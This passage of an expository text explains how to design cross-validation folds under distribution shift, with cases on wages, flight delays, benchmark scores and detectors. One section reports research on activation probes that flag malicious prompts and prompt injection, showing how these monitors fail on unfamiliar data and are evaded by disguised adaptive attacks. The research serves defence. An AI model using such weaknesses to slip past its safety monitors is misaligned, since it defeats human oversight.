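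With a longer record, cross-validation with equal weights might have taken much longer to select the other predictor. The first fold validated on 1980, so only three folds came from years in which sex was the better predictor. If the survey data had begun in 1950 and sex had been the better predictor in those earlier years too, the later folds would have had to outweigh about 30 such folds.

The number of workers in each year's sample also mattered. The table gives the average excess risk for the years 1986 to 2025, in thousandths. For comparison, the average squared error of the predictions was about 280 thousandths.

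| Workers sampled per year | Newest fold only | Half-life weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.8 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 2,000 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

With 2,000 workers a year, using only the newest fold worked best, because one year of validation data was enough to rank the five regressions. With 50 workers a year, it was by far the worst choice, because a ranking based on one small sample is often wrong. The weights mattered less when each fold trained on more years. With 50 workers a year, equal weights did worse than the best decay rate by 8.3 thousandths when each fold trained on one year, but by only 0.3 thousandths when each trained on ten.

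The evidence on how fast each weighting adapts comes from a single change. The choice between the five regressions is also somewhat artificial, because an analyst would normally put all five characteristics into one model.

### Sixteen years of flight delays

Baranovski chose the second record, monthly data on US domestic flights from 2010 to 2025, because its changes do not last. Most months have 400,000 to 650,000 flights. The task was to predict how many minutes late a flight would arrive, and the five candidates used the departure hour, the airline, the origin airport, the destination airport or the day of the week. Each fold trained on five months and validated on one.

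Departure hour was the best predictor in 137 of the 186 months in which the test used a model. In the other 49, another predictor was slightly better, usually for only a month or two at a time, so the newest month was a poor guide to the next. With 2,000 sampled flights a month, weighting all folds equally led to choosing departure hour every time, while using only the newest fold led to repeated switches to whichever predictor had just been best.

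Equal weights were the best of the three weightings from 250 flights a month upward, and the newest fold was the worst, by the margins shown in the table.

| Flights sampled per month | Extra squared error of the newest fold, compared with equal weights |
|---|---|
| 250 | 5.6 |
| 2,000 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.56 |
| All flights used for validation | 0.35 |

Most of the newest fold's loss at 250 flights came from noise, but it still lost when it could validate on every flight, so more data would not have eliminated the loss. The losses were small compared with the variation between months, as the best model's squared error ranged from 355 to 1,452. The half-life weights did nearly as well as the best decay rate with 2,000 or more flights, but at 250 flights their excess risk was 2.4 times the lowest.

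All three weightings did far worse with 100 flights a month or fewer. Each fold then trained on at most 500 flights, too few to estimate a separate average delay for each of 31 groups of airports. The day-of-week model, which has only seven groups, usually scored better. Baranovski counted this as a mistake because the definition of deployment risk assumes models fitted to unlimited data. An analyst with only 500 flights might have been right to choose the simpler model.

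Because delays are seasonal, Baranovski tried giving more weight to old folds from the same calendar month than to recent ones, but this did no better than equal weights. When a predictor other than departure hour was best in some month, it was best again in the same month a year later only 12% of the time. Seasonal weights could work better elsewhere. *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* (2023) reports that small language models trained on one month of news did relatively well on the same month in other years.

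The two records show that the right weights depend on the data. But Baranovski picked them as examples of lasting and passing change, so they don't show how often each kind occurs.

### Choosing the weights from the data

The bound cannot settle the choice, because it depends on L and α, which are unknown, and is far too loose. For the wage data with 2,000 workers a year and 45 equally weighted folds, the noise term alone is about 0.12 at 95% confidence, while the excess risk under equal weights averaged 0.0008. Baranovski reports that the noise terms were typically about 200 times the observed excess risk. They are so large because the bound allows for losses as high as 11.2, while a typical loss was about 0.28. The bound is useful only for showing which way the weights should move. It correctly implies that they should shift toward recent folds as each period supplies more observations.

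Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, proposed a way to learn from the data how far back to look. They average a model's losses over the k most recent periods and ignore everything older. If the expected loss changes by at most Δ per period and each period has one observation, the error of this average is roughly

$$(k-1)\Delta + \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

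The first part is drift and the second is noise. With Δ at 0.01, the sum is smallest when k is about 14. If the drift is ten times slower, the best k is about 63. The speed of the drift is unknown, so their method estimates it:

1. Calculate the average loss over the latest k periods for every possible k.
2. Estimate how noisy each average is.
3. Compare each average with those over shorter windows. If two averages differ by more than noise can explain, treat the excess as drift.
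4. Choose the k with the smallest sum of estimated drift and noise.

To compare two models, they apply these steps to the difference between the models' losses. With many candidates, they run a knockout tournament. They tested the method on the monthly record of apartment prices in Dubai and on the weekly share of machine learning papers on the preprint server arXiv that concerned deep learning, estimated from 20 papers a week. The table gives the error of the candidate chosen with each window.

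| Window used to compare models | Paper topics (excess error, in thousandths) | Dubai prices (mean squared error) |
|---|---|---|
| Latest period only | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 periods | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| 16 periods | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 periods | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| 256 periods | 1.9 | 0.095 |
| Chosen from the data | 2.4 | 0.071 |

Long windows were best for paper topics, which changed slowly and had few observations per week, while short windows were best for Dubai, where prices moved abruptly. The method came reasonably close to the best window in both cases without advance information about which kind of record it was given. However, a fixed window of 16 periods would have done equally well on both, so the experiments are stronger evidence that the method is safe than that it is worth the trouble.

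### Scoring language models as forecasting

Cross-validation on the wage and flight records involved training new models for each fold. Developers choosing a language model for a product usually compare existing models' scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. They don't retrain the models, so each fold contains only the questions from one period. Drift between training and validation periods is therefore not an issue, but developers still need to know how well a score on old questions predicts the score on future ones.

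Most benchmarks pool questions from many years into one score. Thomas and colleagues tested how well this works on 12 datasets of dated items, including patents, court cases, biomedical abstracts and software vulnerability reports. They ran 13 open models, six of them also in a mode that writes out its reasoning first, and counted each mode as a separate model, for 19 in total. They predicted each model's score in a given year or month from its scores in earlier ones.

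The table gives the average error of the predictions in percentage points. Exponential smoothing is a weighted average whose weights shrink by a constant factor with age, as in the half-life rule. ARIMA is a standard statistical model that predicts a series from its past values and past prediction errors. Chronos-2 is a neural network trained to forecast time series in general.

| Prediction method | Next year's score | Next month's score |
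|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.08 | 2.16 |
| Straight-line trend | 2.76 | 1.53 |
| Trend that flattens out (damped Holt) | 2.36 | 1.39 |
| ARIMA | 2.27 | 1.43 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 |
| Latest score | 2.00 | 1.74 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 |

For predicting scores a year ahead, using the latest score instead of the historical average cut the error by about a third. More elaborate forecasting added almost nothing, and extending a straight-line trend was worse than assuming no change. For predictions a month ahead, every forecasting method beat using the latest score, probably because monthly scores are noisier. If a dataset has 10,000 items a year and a model gets about half of them right, a yearly score has a standard error of 0.5 points but a monthly score has one of about 1.7. Averaging over several recent months removes much of that noise.

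Old scores can mislead because the models did better on recent items in some tasks and worse in others. Recorded answers can also go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) examined five well-known question sets and found that 24% to 64% of the recorded answers to time-sensitive questions no longer matched the facts. Weighting doesn't correct wrong answers, although recent questions are less likely to have them.

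A weakness of the main experiment is that most of the "future" years had already passed when the models came out in 2024 and 2025. Several datasets end between 2019 and 2022. A model's score on 2015 patents may predict its score on 2016 patents because neighboring years are alike, but developers want to know how the model will do on material written after its training.

LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with release dates, allows a more direct test. Thomas and colleagues used the published results of 28 models on problems from May 2023 to April 2025. The latest monthly score predicted the next one with an average error of 8.5 points, compared with 15.5 for the historical average. Models may have seen the older problems in training, which would raise their early scores. When Thomas and colleagues used only problems released after each model's training data ended, the latest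 score still had a 39% lower error than the historical average. None of the forecasting methods beat the latest score here.

### When the newest score picks the wrong model

For yearly scores, predicting each model's score better also led to better choices among models, which is not always the case. Choosing by the latest score or by Chronos-2 roughly halved how often the chosen model was more than two points worse than the best one. In the most extreme case, sorting arXiv papers into categories by title, the historical average favored Llama-3.1-70B in all 11 test years, although Qwen3-32B with reasoning was better in ten of them. The average kept the old ranking, just as equal weights kept the old best predictor of wages.

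For monthly scores, the latest score gave better predictions than the historical average, but using it to choose between models led to worse choices. Thomas and colleagues explain this by splitting each prediction error into a part shared by all 19 models and a part specific to one model. The shared part, such as the effect of unusually hard questions, cancels when models are compared, as in Wager's analysis of cross-validation. The table shows how much each method reduced the monthly error compared with the historical average.

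| Method | All error | Error specific to each model |
|---|---|---|
| Latest score | 19.8% | 3.3% |
| Chronos-2 | 38.2% | 23.3% |

The latest score's advantage came mostly from following changes in difficulty, which doesn't help in choosing a model. Chronos-2 kept much more of its advantage and led to better model choices than the historical average did.

Thomas and colleagues recommend recent evaluations more strongly than Baranovski recommends recent folds, but their monthly results resemble the flight-delay results. In both, choosing a model by the newest month alone worked worse than using the whole record. The yearly scores resemble the wage data with large samples, where changes lasted and one period was enough to rank the candidates. Weights that decline with age did reasonably well in most of these settings. The half-life rule was never the worst of Baranovski's three weightings for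 either wages or flight delays, and exponential smoothing came close to the best forecaster for both yearly and monthly scores.

How quickly an evaluation becomes outdated also depends on the subject. In another experiment, Thomas and colleagues trained language models either on all past web text or on the last five years only, and used past evaluations to predict which would do better the following year. Using the most recent yearly evaluation, they picked the better model in 97% of cases. With evaluations five years old, they did so only 51% of the time for general web text. For biomedical abstracts and arXiv papers, the old evaluations worked almost as well as new ones.

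## Detectors of malicious prompts and machine-written text: leaving out one dataset at a time

Companies that run language models also have to decide which incoming prompts are malicious. Some people ask for harmful content or try to get around a model's safety training. Others plant instructions in an email or web page that someone else's AI agent will read, an attack called prompt injection. A prompt classifier gives each text a score, and the company blocks or reviews the texts that score above a threshold.

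Developers usually train and test these classifiers on public datasets that different research groups built for different purposes. The datasets are natural groups, like the trials in the lung cancer study, and leave-one-dataset-out cross-validation holds out each in turn.

### Linear probes

Some prompt classifiers are separate models that read the text. A cheaper kind uses numbers that the monitored language model has to calculate anyway. As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns every word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a logistic regression on the activations at one layer. If h is the list of activations for a prompt, the probe's score is

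$$P(\text{malicious}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},$$

where training on labeled prompts sets b and the coefficients w. The language model itself stays the same.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used somewhat more elaborate probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes did about as well as a separate language model and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Google now uses probes to monitor Gemini.

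### Near-perfect scores that did not carry over

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), of the security company Zenity, tested linear probes on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The probes used as input the last-layer activations of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B at the end of the user's message. Two of the datasets consisted of attempts to extract the same password from a model, so Fomin merged them, leaving 17 folds for leave-one-dataset-out cross-validation.

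| How Fomin tested the probe | AUC |
|---|---|
| Random 5-fold cross-validation | 0.996 |
| Official test sets of six datasets | 0.997 |
| Leave-one-dataset-out | 0.912 |

At an AUC of 0.996, a benign prompt outscores a malicious one in about 1 of 250 random pairs, compared with about 1 of 11 at an AUC of 0.912. The official test sets did not show this difference because they came from the same sources as the training data.

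The gap also appeared with three other open models.

| Model | Random 5-fold | Leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the AUCs in the table imply a gap of about 17 for the smallest model. An earlier paper, *False Sense of Security* (2025), found a similar pattern. Its probes were more than 98% accurate on familiar data but lost 15 to 99 points on data from other sources.

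The averages hide large differences between datasets. For the six datasets with official test sets, Fomin compared accuracy on those test sets with accuracy when the whole dataset was left out of training.

| Dataset | Share malicious | Official test set | Dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
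| Enron (company emails) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two accuracies come from different samples of each dataset, so the gaps between them are approximate. Which datasets the probe did poorly on also depended on the language model. In one dataset of injected instructions, the probe detected 98.9% of the attacks with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B.

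### How the source gives away the label

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones. These 11 datasets supply 61% of the prompts, and two of the other six are more than 90% malicious. Someone who knew only which dataset each prompt came from could label about 90% of the prompts correctly by always guessing that dataset's more common label.

The activations reveal which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin trained a classifier to identify the source among 18 datasets, where random guessing would be right 5.6% of the time. Its accuracy was 96.6% with a processed version of the activations and 89.1% with the raw activations, which the main probe used. As in the blood data, a model can therefore score well under random folds partly by recognizing the source, for instance by learning that text formatted like a company email is harmless.

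Single-label datasets explain only part of the drop in accuracy. In the five datasets with a real mixture of labels, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower under leave-one-dataset-out than under random folds. Recognizing the source reveals less about the label in those datasets, so the probe probably also used patterns within each dataset, such as a template its creators used to write the attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) describes a clear case, in which a text classifier scored 100% on a random split where 70.1% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. Its accuracy fell to 75.5% on a test set made up mostly of three kinds of attack it had not trained on.

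Part of Fomin's gap may come from how it was calculated. Fomin gave malicious and benign prompts equal total weight in training, which avoided most of the kind of distortion that single-diagnosis studies caused in the blood data. But the leave-one-dataset-out AUC still ranks scores from 17 different probes together. If one probe gives systematically higher scores than another, the pooled AUC falls even when each probe ranks its own dataset well. The five random-fold probes hardly have this problem because they train on nearly the same mixture.

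### Measuring which features depend on one dataset

To find out what the probe relied on, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any one text. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a single concept, such as role-play or computer code. Fomin trained a probe on these features and then retrained it without each dataset in turn. If $w_j$ is the coefficient of feature j with all the data and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its coefficient without dataset i, the feature's retention is

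$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

Suppose a feature's coefficient is 2.0 with all the data. It stays between 1.8 and 2.1 when most of the datasets are left out one at a time, but falls to 0.06 without one particular dataset. The retention is then 0.06/2.0 = 0.03. One real feature had this retention, although it was active much more often in malicious prompts than in benign ones. Checking only how often features are active in each class would not have revealed its dependence on one dataset.

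Of the 50 features with the largest coefficients, 14 (28%) had a retention below 0.5, and Fomin called these shortcuts. The share would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7. Low retention doesn't always indicate a shortcut, though. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, a feature that correctly detects this attack will lose its coefficient when that dataset is left out.

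Removing all 14 shortcut features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, probably because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

### Remedies that did not close the gap

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none changed the leave-one-dataset-out score by more than two points. Training the classifier so that a second network cannot predict which dataset a prompt came from raised the score by 0.4 points on average, but the results were unstable from run to run. Giving more weight to small datasets or balancing the kinds of attack lowered the score by 0.5 to 1 point, and balancing the labels within each dataset made no difference. Deleting the shortcut features raised the score by 0.7 points on Gemma.

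Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset lowered the average score by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. That average includes a gain of 21 points on one dataset and a loss of 34 on another. Some of the directions removed evidently also help to identify attacks, so removing them discards useful information.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, later had more success by changing the input. They appended a short instruction to each prompt that asked the language model to classify it, and applied the probe to the activations at the end of that instruction. Under leave-one-dataset-out validation, this raised the AUC by up to about 4 points. An instruction to sort the prompt into meaningless classes "A" and "B" worked about as well as one that named the classes malicious and benign. They present this as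 a way to get a better probe, not as a way to eliminate the gap.

A dataset with only malicious prompts has no AUC of its own, so they ranked the malicious prompts from every dataset against one shared set of benign prompts. This gives each dataset an AUC, but differences between these AUCs reflect only the datasets' attacks and not how the probe handles different kinds of harmless text.

### Holding out a whole kind of attack

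A held-out dataset can still be closely related to some of the training data, as one arm of a lung cancer trial was. Fomin therefore repeated the test, holding out all the datasets in one category at once.

| Category held out | Accuracy, one dataset held out | Accuracy, whole category held out |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for harmful content | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Attempts to bypass safety training | 70.8% | 69.8% |
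| Instructions planted in other text | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Benign prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Most of the change came from the first category, whose two datasets have very similar activations. When Fomin held out only one of them, the probe learned what to look for from the other. In the other categories, training on related datasets helped little, and the probe's score on one dataset of planted instructions rose 9.9 points when the related datasets were held out too.

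Which estimate is more relevant depends on whether the next attack will be a variant of a known kind or something new. The category results give some idea of performance on new kinds of attack, though they come from only four categories.

Leaving out groups sometimes makes no difference. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for attempts to make a model reveal its operator's hidden instructions. When the researchers held out each of four families of attack in turn, the detector still caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average and raised no false alarms. This may be because the four families resemble each other. The harmless test prompts also came from the same pool as the harmless training prompts, so only the attacks were of a new kind. In Fomin's data, the probe wrongly flagged 0.4% of the prompts in one unfamiliar benign dataset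 and 17.4% of the Enron emails, so unfamiliar harmless text can be a serious problem by itself.

### Real users and adaptive opponents

Fomin did not score any prompts from a deployed product. Leave-one-dataset-out validation estimates the error on another public dataset collected by researchers. Real traffic may differ from these datasets more or less than they differ from each other, and Fomin accepts that the estimate could be too high or too low for real traffic.

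There is evidence that the difference matters for harmless prompts. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on four open models. They set each probe's threshold to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a curated collection of harmless instructions that had also supplied some of the training data. They then applied the same thresholds to ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users, and also tried thresholds based on other ToxicChat prompts.

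| Model | Harmless ToxicChat prompts flagged, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The probes flagged two to four times as many real prompts as intended, and correcting the thresholds lowered their detection rates by 20 to 36 percentage points. In 100,000 prompts, 100 of them malicious, the Llama-2 probe with its original threshold would catch about 95 attacks and raise almost 20,000 false alarms. At a stricter limit of 1% false positives, the four probes caught only 19% to 42% of attacks, even though their AUCs were 0.88 to 0.95. An AUC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that no company could use.

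Dolly is also one of Fomin's 18 datasets, and the probe flagged its prompts less often than those of any other held-out dataset. A false-alarm estimate based on Dolly alone would have been far too low for real users, while one based on the Enron emails would have been closer to the rates in the table. Fomin's average over five benign datasets has no particular connection to any one product's traffic.

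Developers with real traffic can choose the shift more deliberately. Kramár and colleagues trained on traffic from one Google product, then validated on chat prompts and tested on coding prompts from another. Because they expected some users to submit very long inputs, they also tested on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) after training only on short ones. A simple linear probe missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones. Adding long inputs to a more complex probe's training data reduced its misses on long attacks from 87.9% to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive. A redesigned probe trained only on short inputs missed 3.0% of long attacks.

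Attackers who notice which prompts get past a classifier will send more of those, so future cases depend on the classifier itself, as in drug discovery, where a model changes which compounds chemists make. No split of existing data can reproduce this shift, because nobody wrote the existing attacks to evade the new classifier. Fomin recommends testing with live opponents as well as leaving out one dataset at a time. Kramár and colleagues came closer to reproducing this adaptation by having a language model disguise known attacks. The probe they selected missed 42% of the disguised attacks, compared with 8.6% of the undisguised ones. They state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

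### Detecting machine-written text

Detectors of machine-written text have a similar problem, and the groups left out can be topics, the models that generated the text, or whole benchmarks. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to detect machine-written text. Their largest benchmark, MAGE, has 437,000 texts from ten domains, such as news, reviews and stories, written by people or by one of 27 language models. Besides the AUC, they measured detection at a 1% false-positive rate, the share of machine-written texts that the detector catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 1% of the human-written ones.

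The next table shows how well the detector did on MAGE with different training data.

| Training data | AUC | Detection at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| All ten MAGE domains | 0.982 | 80.1% |
| The nine other MAGE domains (average over ten rounds) | 0.934 | 58.8% |
| Three other benchmarks, pooled | 0.57–0.61 | not reported |
| One other benchmark | 0.53–0.61 | 3.4–11.9% |

Holding out a domain changes the subject but leaves the same 27 language models in the training data. Holding out the benchmark changes the language models too, and the detector then did little better than guessing. An analyst who held out only domains would have concluded that the detector works fairly well on unfamiliar text.

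The size of the drop also depends on which benchmark is left out. Shen and colleagues tried three ways of pooling the other benchmarks. With the best one, the AUC fell from 1.000 to 0.997 on a benchmark of scientific peer reviews, but from 0.982 to 0.610 on MAGE. A change of benchmark isn't always harder than a change of domain. The detector trained on MAGE caught 89.6% of the machine-written texts in a separate collection of ChatGPT answers, more than it caught in MAGE itself.

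Even the 58.8% is too favorable for someone who can't adjust the threshold, because Shen and colleagues set it separately for each held-out domain, which requires human-written texts from that domain. Without this adjustment, the detector gave 60.4% of the human-written texts from unseen domains a probability of at least 0.95 of being machine-written. A teacher who used 0.95 as the threshold would therefore falsely accuse most honest writers in those domains. The AUC of 0.934 doesn't reflect this problem, which also occurred with the Dolly thresholds.

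Shen and colleagues recovered part of the loss by adapting the detector to each new domain with ten labeled examples of each class. Combining the adapted detector with the original one raised detection from 58.8% to 69.0%.

### Predicting whether code is correct

In the MAGE results, the larger change of group caused the larger drop, but this doesn't hold in general because the drop also depends on what the model predicts. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had language models write programs and then judge each one correct or incorrect. A linear probe on the model's activations during this judgment predicted either whether the program would pass its tests or whether the model's verdict was right.

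They changed either the programming language (Python, C++ or Java) or the benchmark. LiveCodeBench has competition-style problems, while BigCodeBench has practical tasks that use software libraries. The table gives AUCs for the model Qwen3-Coder-30B. The first number in each cell is for a probe trained on the same kind of data as the test set, and the second is for a probe trained on the other kind.

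| What changed | Is the program correct? | Is the verdict right? |
|---|---|---|
| Programming language | 0.878 → 0.790 | 0.761 → 0.668 |
| Benchmark, tested on BigCodeBench | 0.688 → 0.656 | 0.639 → 0.480 |
| Benchmark, tested on LiveCodeBench | 0.844 → 0.697 | 0.699 → 0.516 |

For the verdict, the probe's performance fell about twice as much on a new benchmark as on a new language, ending close to chance. For the program, performance fell 9 points on a new language and 3 or 15 points on a new benchmark, depending on the direction of transfer.

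As with the Ukrainian court decisions, the scores being compared have to come from the same test set. A probe trained on LiveCodeBench scored 19 points lower on BigCodeBench than on LiveCodeBench, mostly because BigCodeBench is harder to predict.

Campos and colleagues kept all the programs for a given problem in the same part of the data, but the probe could still learn what difficult problems look like. A probe that used only the activations from before the model had written any code reached an AUC of 0.891, about the same as the 0.886 of a probe that had access to the finished program. At distinguishing correct from incorrect programs for the same problem, their AUCs were only 0.514 and 0.553. Such a probe can help a developer decide which problems need testing, but it is of little use for choosing the best of ten solutions to one problem. An AUC pooled across problems doesn't distinguish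 between these uses.

The shift also changed which method was worth using. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the probe predicted program correctness much better than the model's own stated probability of "yes" when the programming language was familiar (0.859 against 0.696). In a new language, the two were about equal (0.693 against 0.691), so the model's own probability became the better choice because it requires no labeled programs.

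## How to choose the shift to mimic

Each of the seven cases imitated a different shift, with mixed results. In the table, "matched design" means the folds or weights meant to imitate deployment.

| Case and measure | Held out | Random folds | Matched design | Truth known? | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer, difference in response rates (lasso) | One trial cohort | 0.34 | 0.18 | Yes, 0.13 in one later trial | Too optimistic |
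| Blood test, AUC for bacterial infection | One study | Too high for unseen studies | 0.92 | One hospital: 0.86, or 0.92 for early patients | None, or slightly optimistic |
| Drug discovery, AUC | Compounds resembling late ones | Usually too high | Closer, but still too high | Yes, the real order of the compounds | Too optimistic |
| Forest biomass, R-squared | Whole regions | 0.53 | 0.14 | Not in Africa, but in a test on an Amazon map | Too pessimistic in the Amazon |
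| German air pollution, RMSE | Single stations and their surroundings, with weights | Higher than the weighted estimate | 15–35% lower than other methods | No | Unknown |
| Wages, choice of predictor | The following year | Not tried | Half-life weights | Yes | Five years late in following a change |
| Malicious prompts, AUC | One dataset | 0.996 | 0.912 | No | Unknown |

In the first three cases, random folds were too optimistic, and the matched design came closer to the truth. But the matched designs erred in both directions. Leaving out one cohort still made the lung cancer biomarker look too good, probably because a very similar cohort stayed in the training data each time. In the Amazon, holding out regions made the map look much worse than it was, because most places on the map had measurements nearby.

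An overly harsh score can lead a hospital to reject a useful model, so it isn't safe to simply pick the design that gives the worst score. Splitting folds by group or time works only if the analyst identifies the right structure in the data, and Keevers (2019) warns in *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation* that the analyst may not know it beforehand. Cross-validation alone does not detect that the analyst has chosen the wrong structure.

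### Which unit will be new

Baygin and colleagues advise deciding what will be new in deployment before choosing a split. Data often have several levels, such as recordings within patients and patients within hospitals. Holding out groups at one level does not hold out the levels above it, so when folds are made of whole patients, the training data still include other patients from the same hospitals.

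| Planned use | What to hold out |
|---|---|
| New recordings from patients the model has trained on | Later recordings of the same patients |
| New patients at the same hospitals | Whole patients |
| Patients at a hospital that joins later | Whole hospitals |
| Hospitals with a new brand of scanner | All hospitals that use one brand |

Leaving out the largest unit is not always right. If a group of hospitals builds a model for its own use, leaving out whole hospitals gives the error at new hospitals, where the model won't be used. If the model will serve both old and new hospitals, the analyst can estimate the error for each kind separately and average the two in the expected proportions, as with the 30% of pupils from new schools in the first section.

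The folds should also withhold any information that the model will not have when it makes a prediction. Baygin and colleagues illustrate this with a teaching example of 10,000 inputs that are pure noise and 60 random labels. Picking the most promising inputs using all the data before creating the folds gives a measured accuracy of 93.3%. Picking them again within each training set lowers it to 51.7%, about the same as guessing.

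Corrections for differences between hospitals can cause a similar problem. Suppose an analyst rescales every scan by the average of all scans from the same hospital. In cross-validation, the analyst can compute this average for the held-out hospital too, but a new hospital has no scans to average on its first day. If the model must work from that day, cross-validation has to leave out the held-out hospital's average.

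### Several changes at once

A new setting often differs from the old ones in several ways. Lu and colleagues give the example of a company planning its first trial of a drug as the initial treatment for a type of lymphoma. The company has data from three earlier trials, none of which matches the planned one.

| Earlier trial | Disease | Drug | Definition of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same as planned | Different | Different |
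| 2 | Different | Same as planned | Different |
| 3 | Different | Same as planned | Same as planned |

The planned trial combines a disease and a drug that both occur in the old data, but never together. Leaving out trial 1 tests the model on a disease and a drug that are both missing from the training data, which is harder. Leaving out trial 3 keeps trial 2, which tested the same drug, in the training data, so this test may be too easy. No choice of folds reproduces the planned combination, so the company has to judge which difference matters most for the predictions.

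Where the data allow it, an analyst can hold out a site and a time period together. Suppose five hospitals have each supplied five years of data, and the model will go to a sixth hospital next year. A fold that mimics this shift would validate on one hospital's last year and train on the other four hospitals' first four years. This trains on 16 of the 25 hospital-years, validates on one and leaves eight unused. The performance estimate will be somewhat pessimistic because the final model trains on all 25.

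Testing each change separately is easier, but the effects may not add up. Suppose a model's error is 10% for its training hospitals during the training period, 14% for new hospitals in that period and 12% for the training hospitals in later years. Adding the two increases gives 16% for a new hospital in a later year, but the actual error could easily be 19% if, for example, hospitals become less alike over time. An analyst who can't hold out both at once should report the two errors separately and state that the combination is untested.

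### How far away or ahead

The right fold design also depends on how far predictions will be from the training data. The biomass model predicted well near its training data but had almost no predictive power 100 km away, and the chemical reaction model lost accuracy with each year after its training data ended. Brenning and Suesse suggest using such distances to describe prediction tasks outside mapping too. In forecasting, the distance could be how far ahead the prediction is, and in a network, it could be the number of links between a new case and the training data.

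For models that predict future events, the distance includes the time it takes to learn the outcomes. Suppose a clinic retrains a model once a year to predict events within the next 90 days. At retraining, the newest usable case is already three months old, because the clinic has to wait that long to learn the outcome. The cases the model is used on during the year therefore come 3 to 15 months after its newest training case, or 9 months on average. If the validation period begins the day after the training period ends and lasts a year, the average distance is only 6 months. A three-month gap between the two periods corrects this.

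When old conditions return, a fold's age is a poor measure of its distance from the coming period. In *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift*, Baranovski points out that an old fold may then resemble that period more than a recent one does. But the mathematical bound on the loss from choosing wrongly gives the old fold little weight unless the recent periods, on which the final model will train, also resemble that fold. The analyst also needs to know that conditions will recur. In the flight data, the brief changes in the best predictor seldom came back a year later.

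Folds can't test shifts larger than those in the data. If a record covers two years, it can't be used to test a model three years after training, and any extension of the error curve beyond two years is a guess.

### Average, spread or worst case

Even with the right folds, the analyst has to decide how to combine the results. Suppose a model errs on 10% of patients at a center with 1,000 patients, and on 20% and 30% at two centers with 100 patients each. Averaging over patients gives 12.5%, which suits someone interested in a typical patient from the same mix of centers. Averaging over centers gives 20%, which suits someone interested in a typical center.

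Performance at a single new center will differ from either average, so its managers need to know how much performance varies between centers. Baygin and colleagues use the example of a study with three centers. Leaving out one center at a time gives three useful tests of how well a model works at a new center, but three centers are too few to describe centers in general with any precision.

Results from three centers give little information about how a model will perform at a fourth. Suppose the AUCs at three held-out centers are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.69, with an average of 0.78 and a standard deviation of 0.082. If AUCs at different centers follow a normal distribution, the usual 95% prediction interval for a fourth center runs from 0.37 to 1.19, which includes every value the model could plausibly have. With 20 centers and the same average and standard deviation, the interval would run from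 0.60 to 0.96. It would still be wide because most of its width would come from real differences between centers.

The lowest of the three AUCs is not a safe lower limit either. If the centers are exchangeable, a fourth is equally likely to take any rank among the four, so it has a one in four chance of doing worse than all three in the study. With 18 groups, as in the blood test data, the chance for a new group is one in 19. The worst observed result matters most when opponents look for a model's weak points, as attackers do with prompt classifiers, but it is an informative limit only when there are many groups.

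Many rows of data cannot make up for few groups. Baygin and colleagues give an approximate formula for the effective sample size when rows come in groups:

$$n_{eff} \approx \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where n is the number of rows, m is the average number of rows per group and ρ is the correlation between rows in the same group. For the 600 brain recordings from 30 people in the first section, with a correlation of 0.6, this gives 600/(1 + 19 × 0.6), or about 48. As the correlation approaches 1, the effective sample size falls to 30, the number of people.

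### What new cases without outcomes can show

Sometimes an analyst has cases from the new setting but not their outcomes. For example, a hospital about to adopt a model can supply the records of its current patients.

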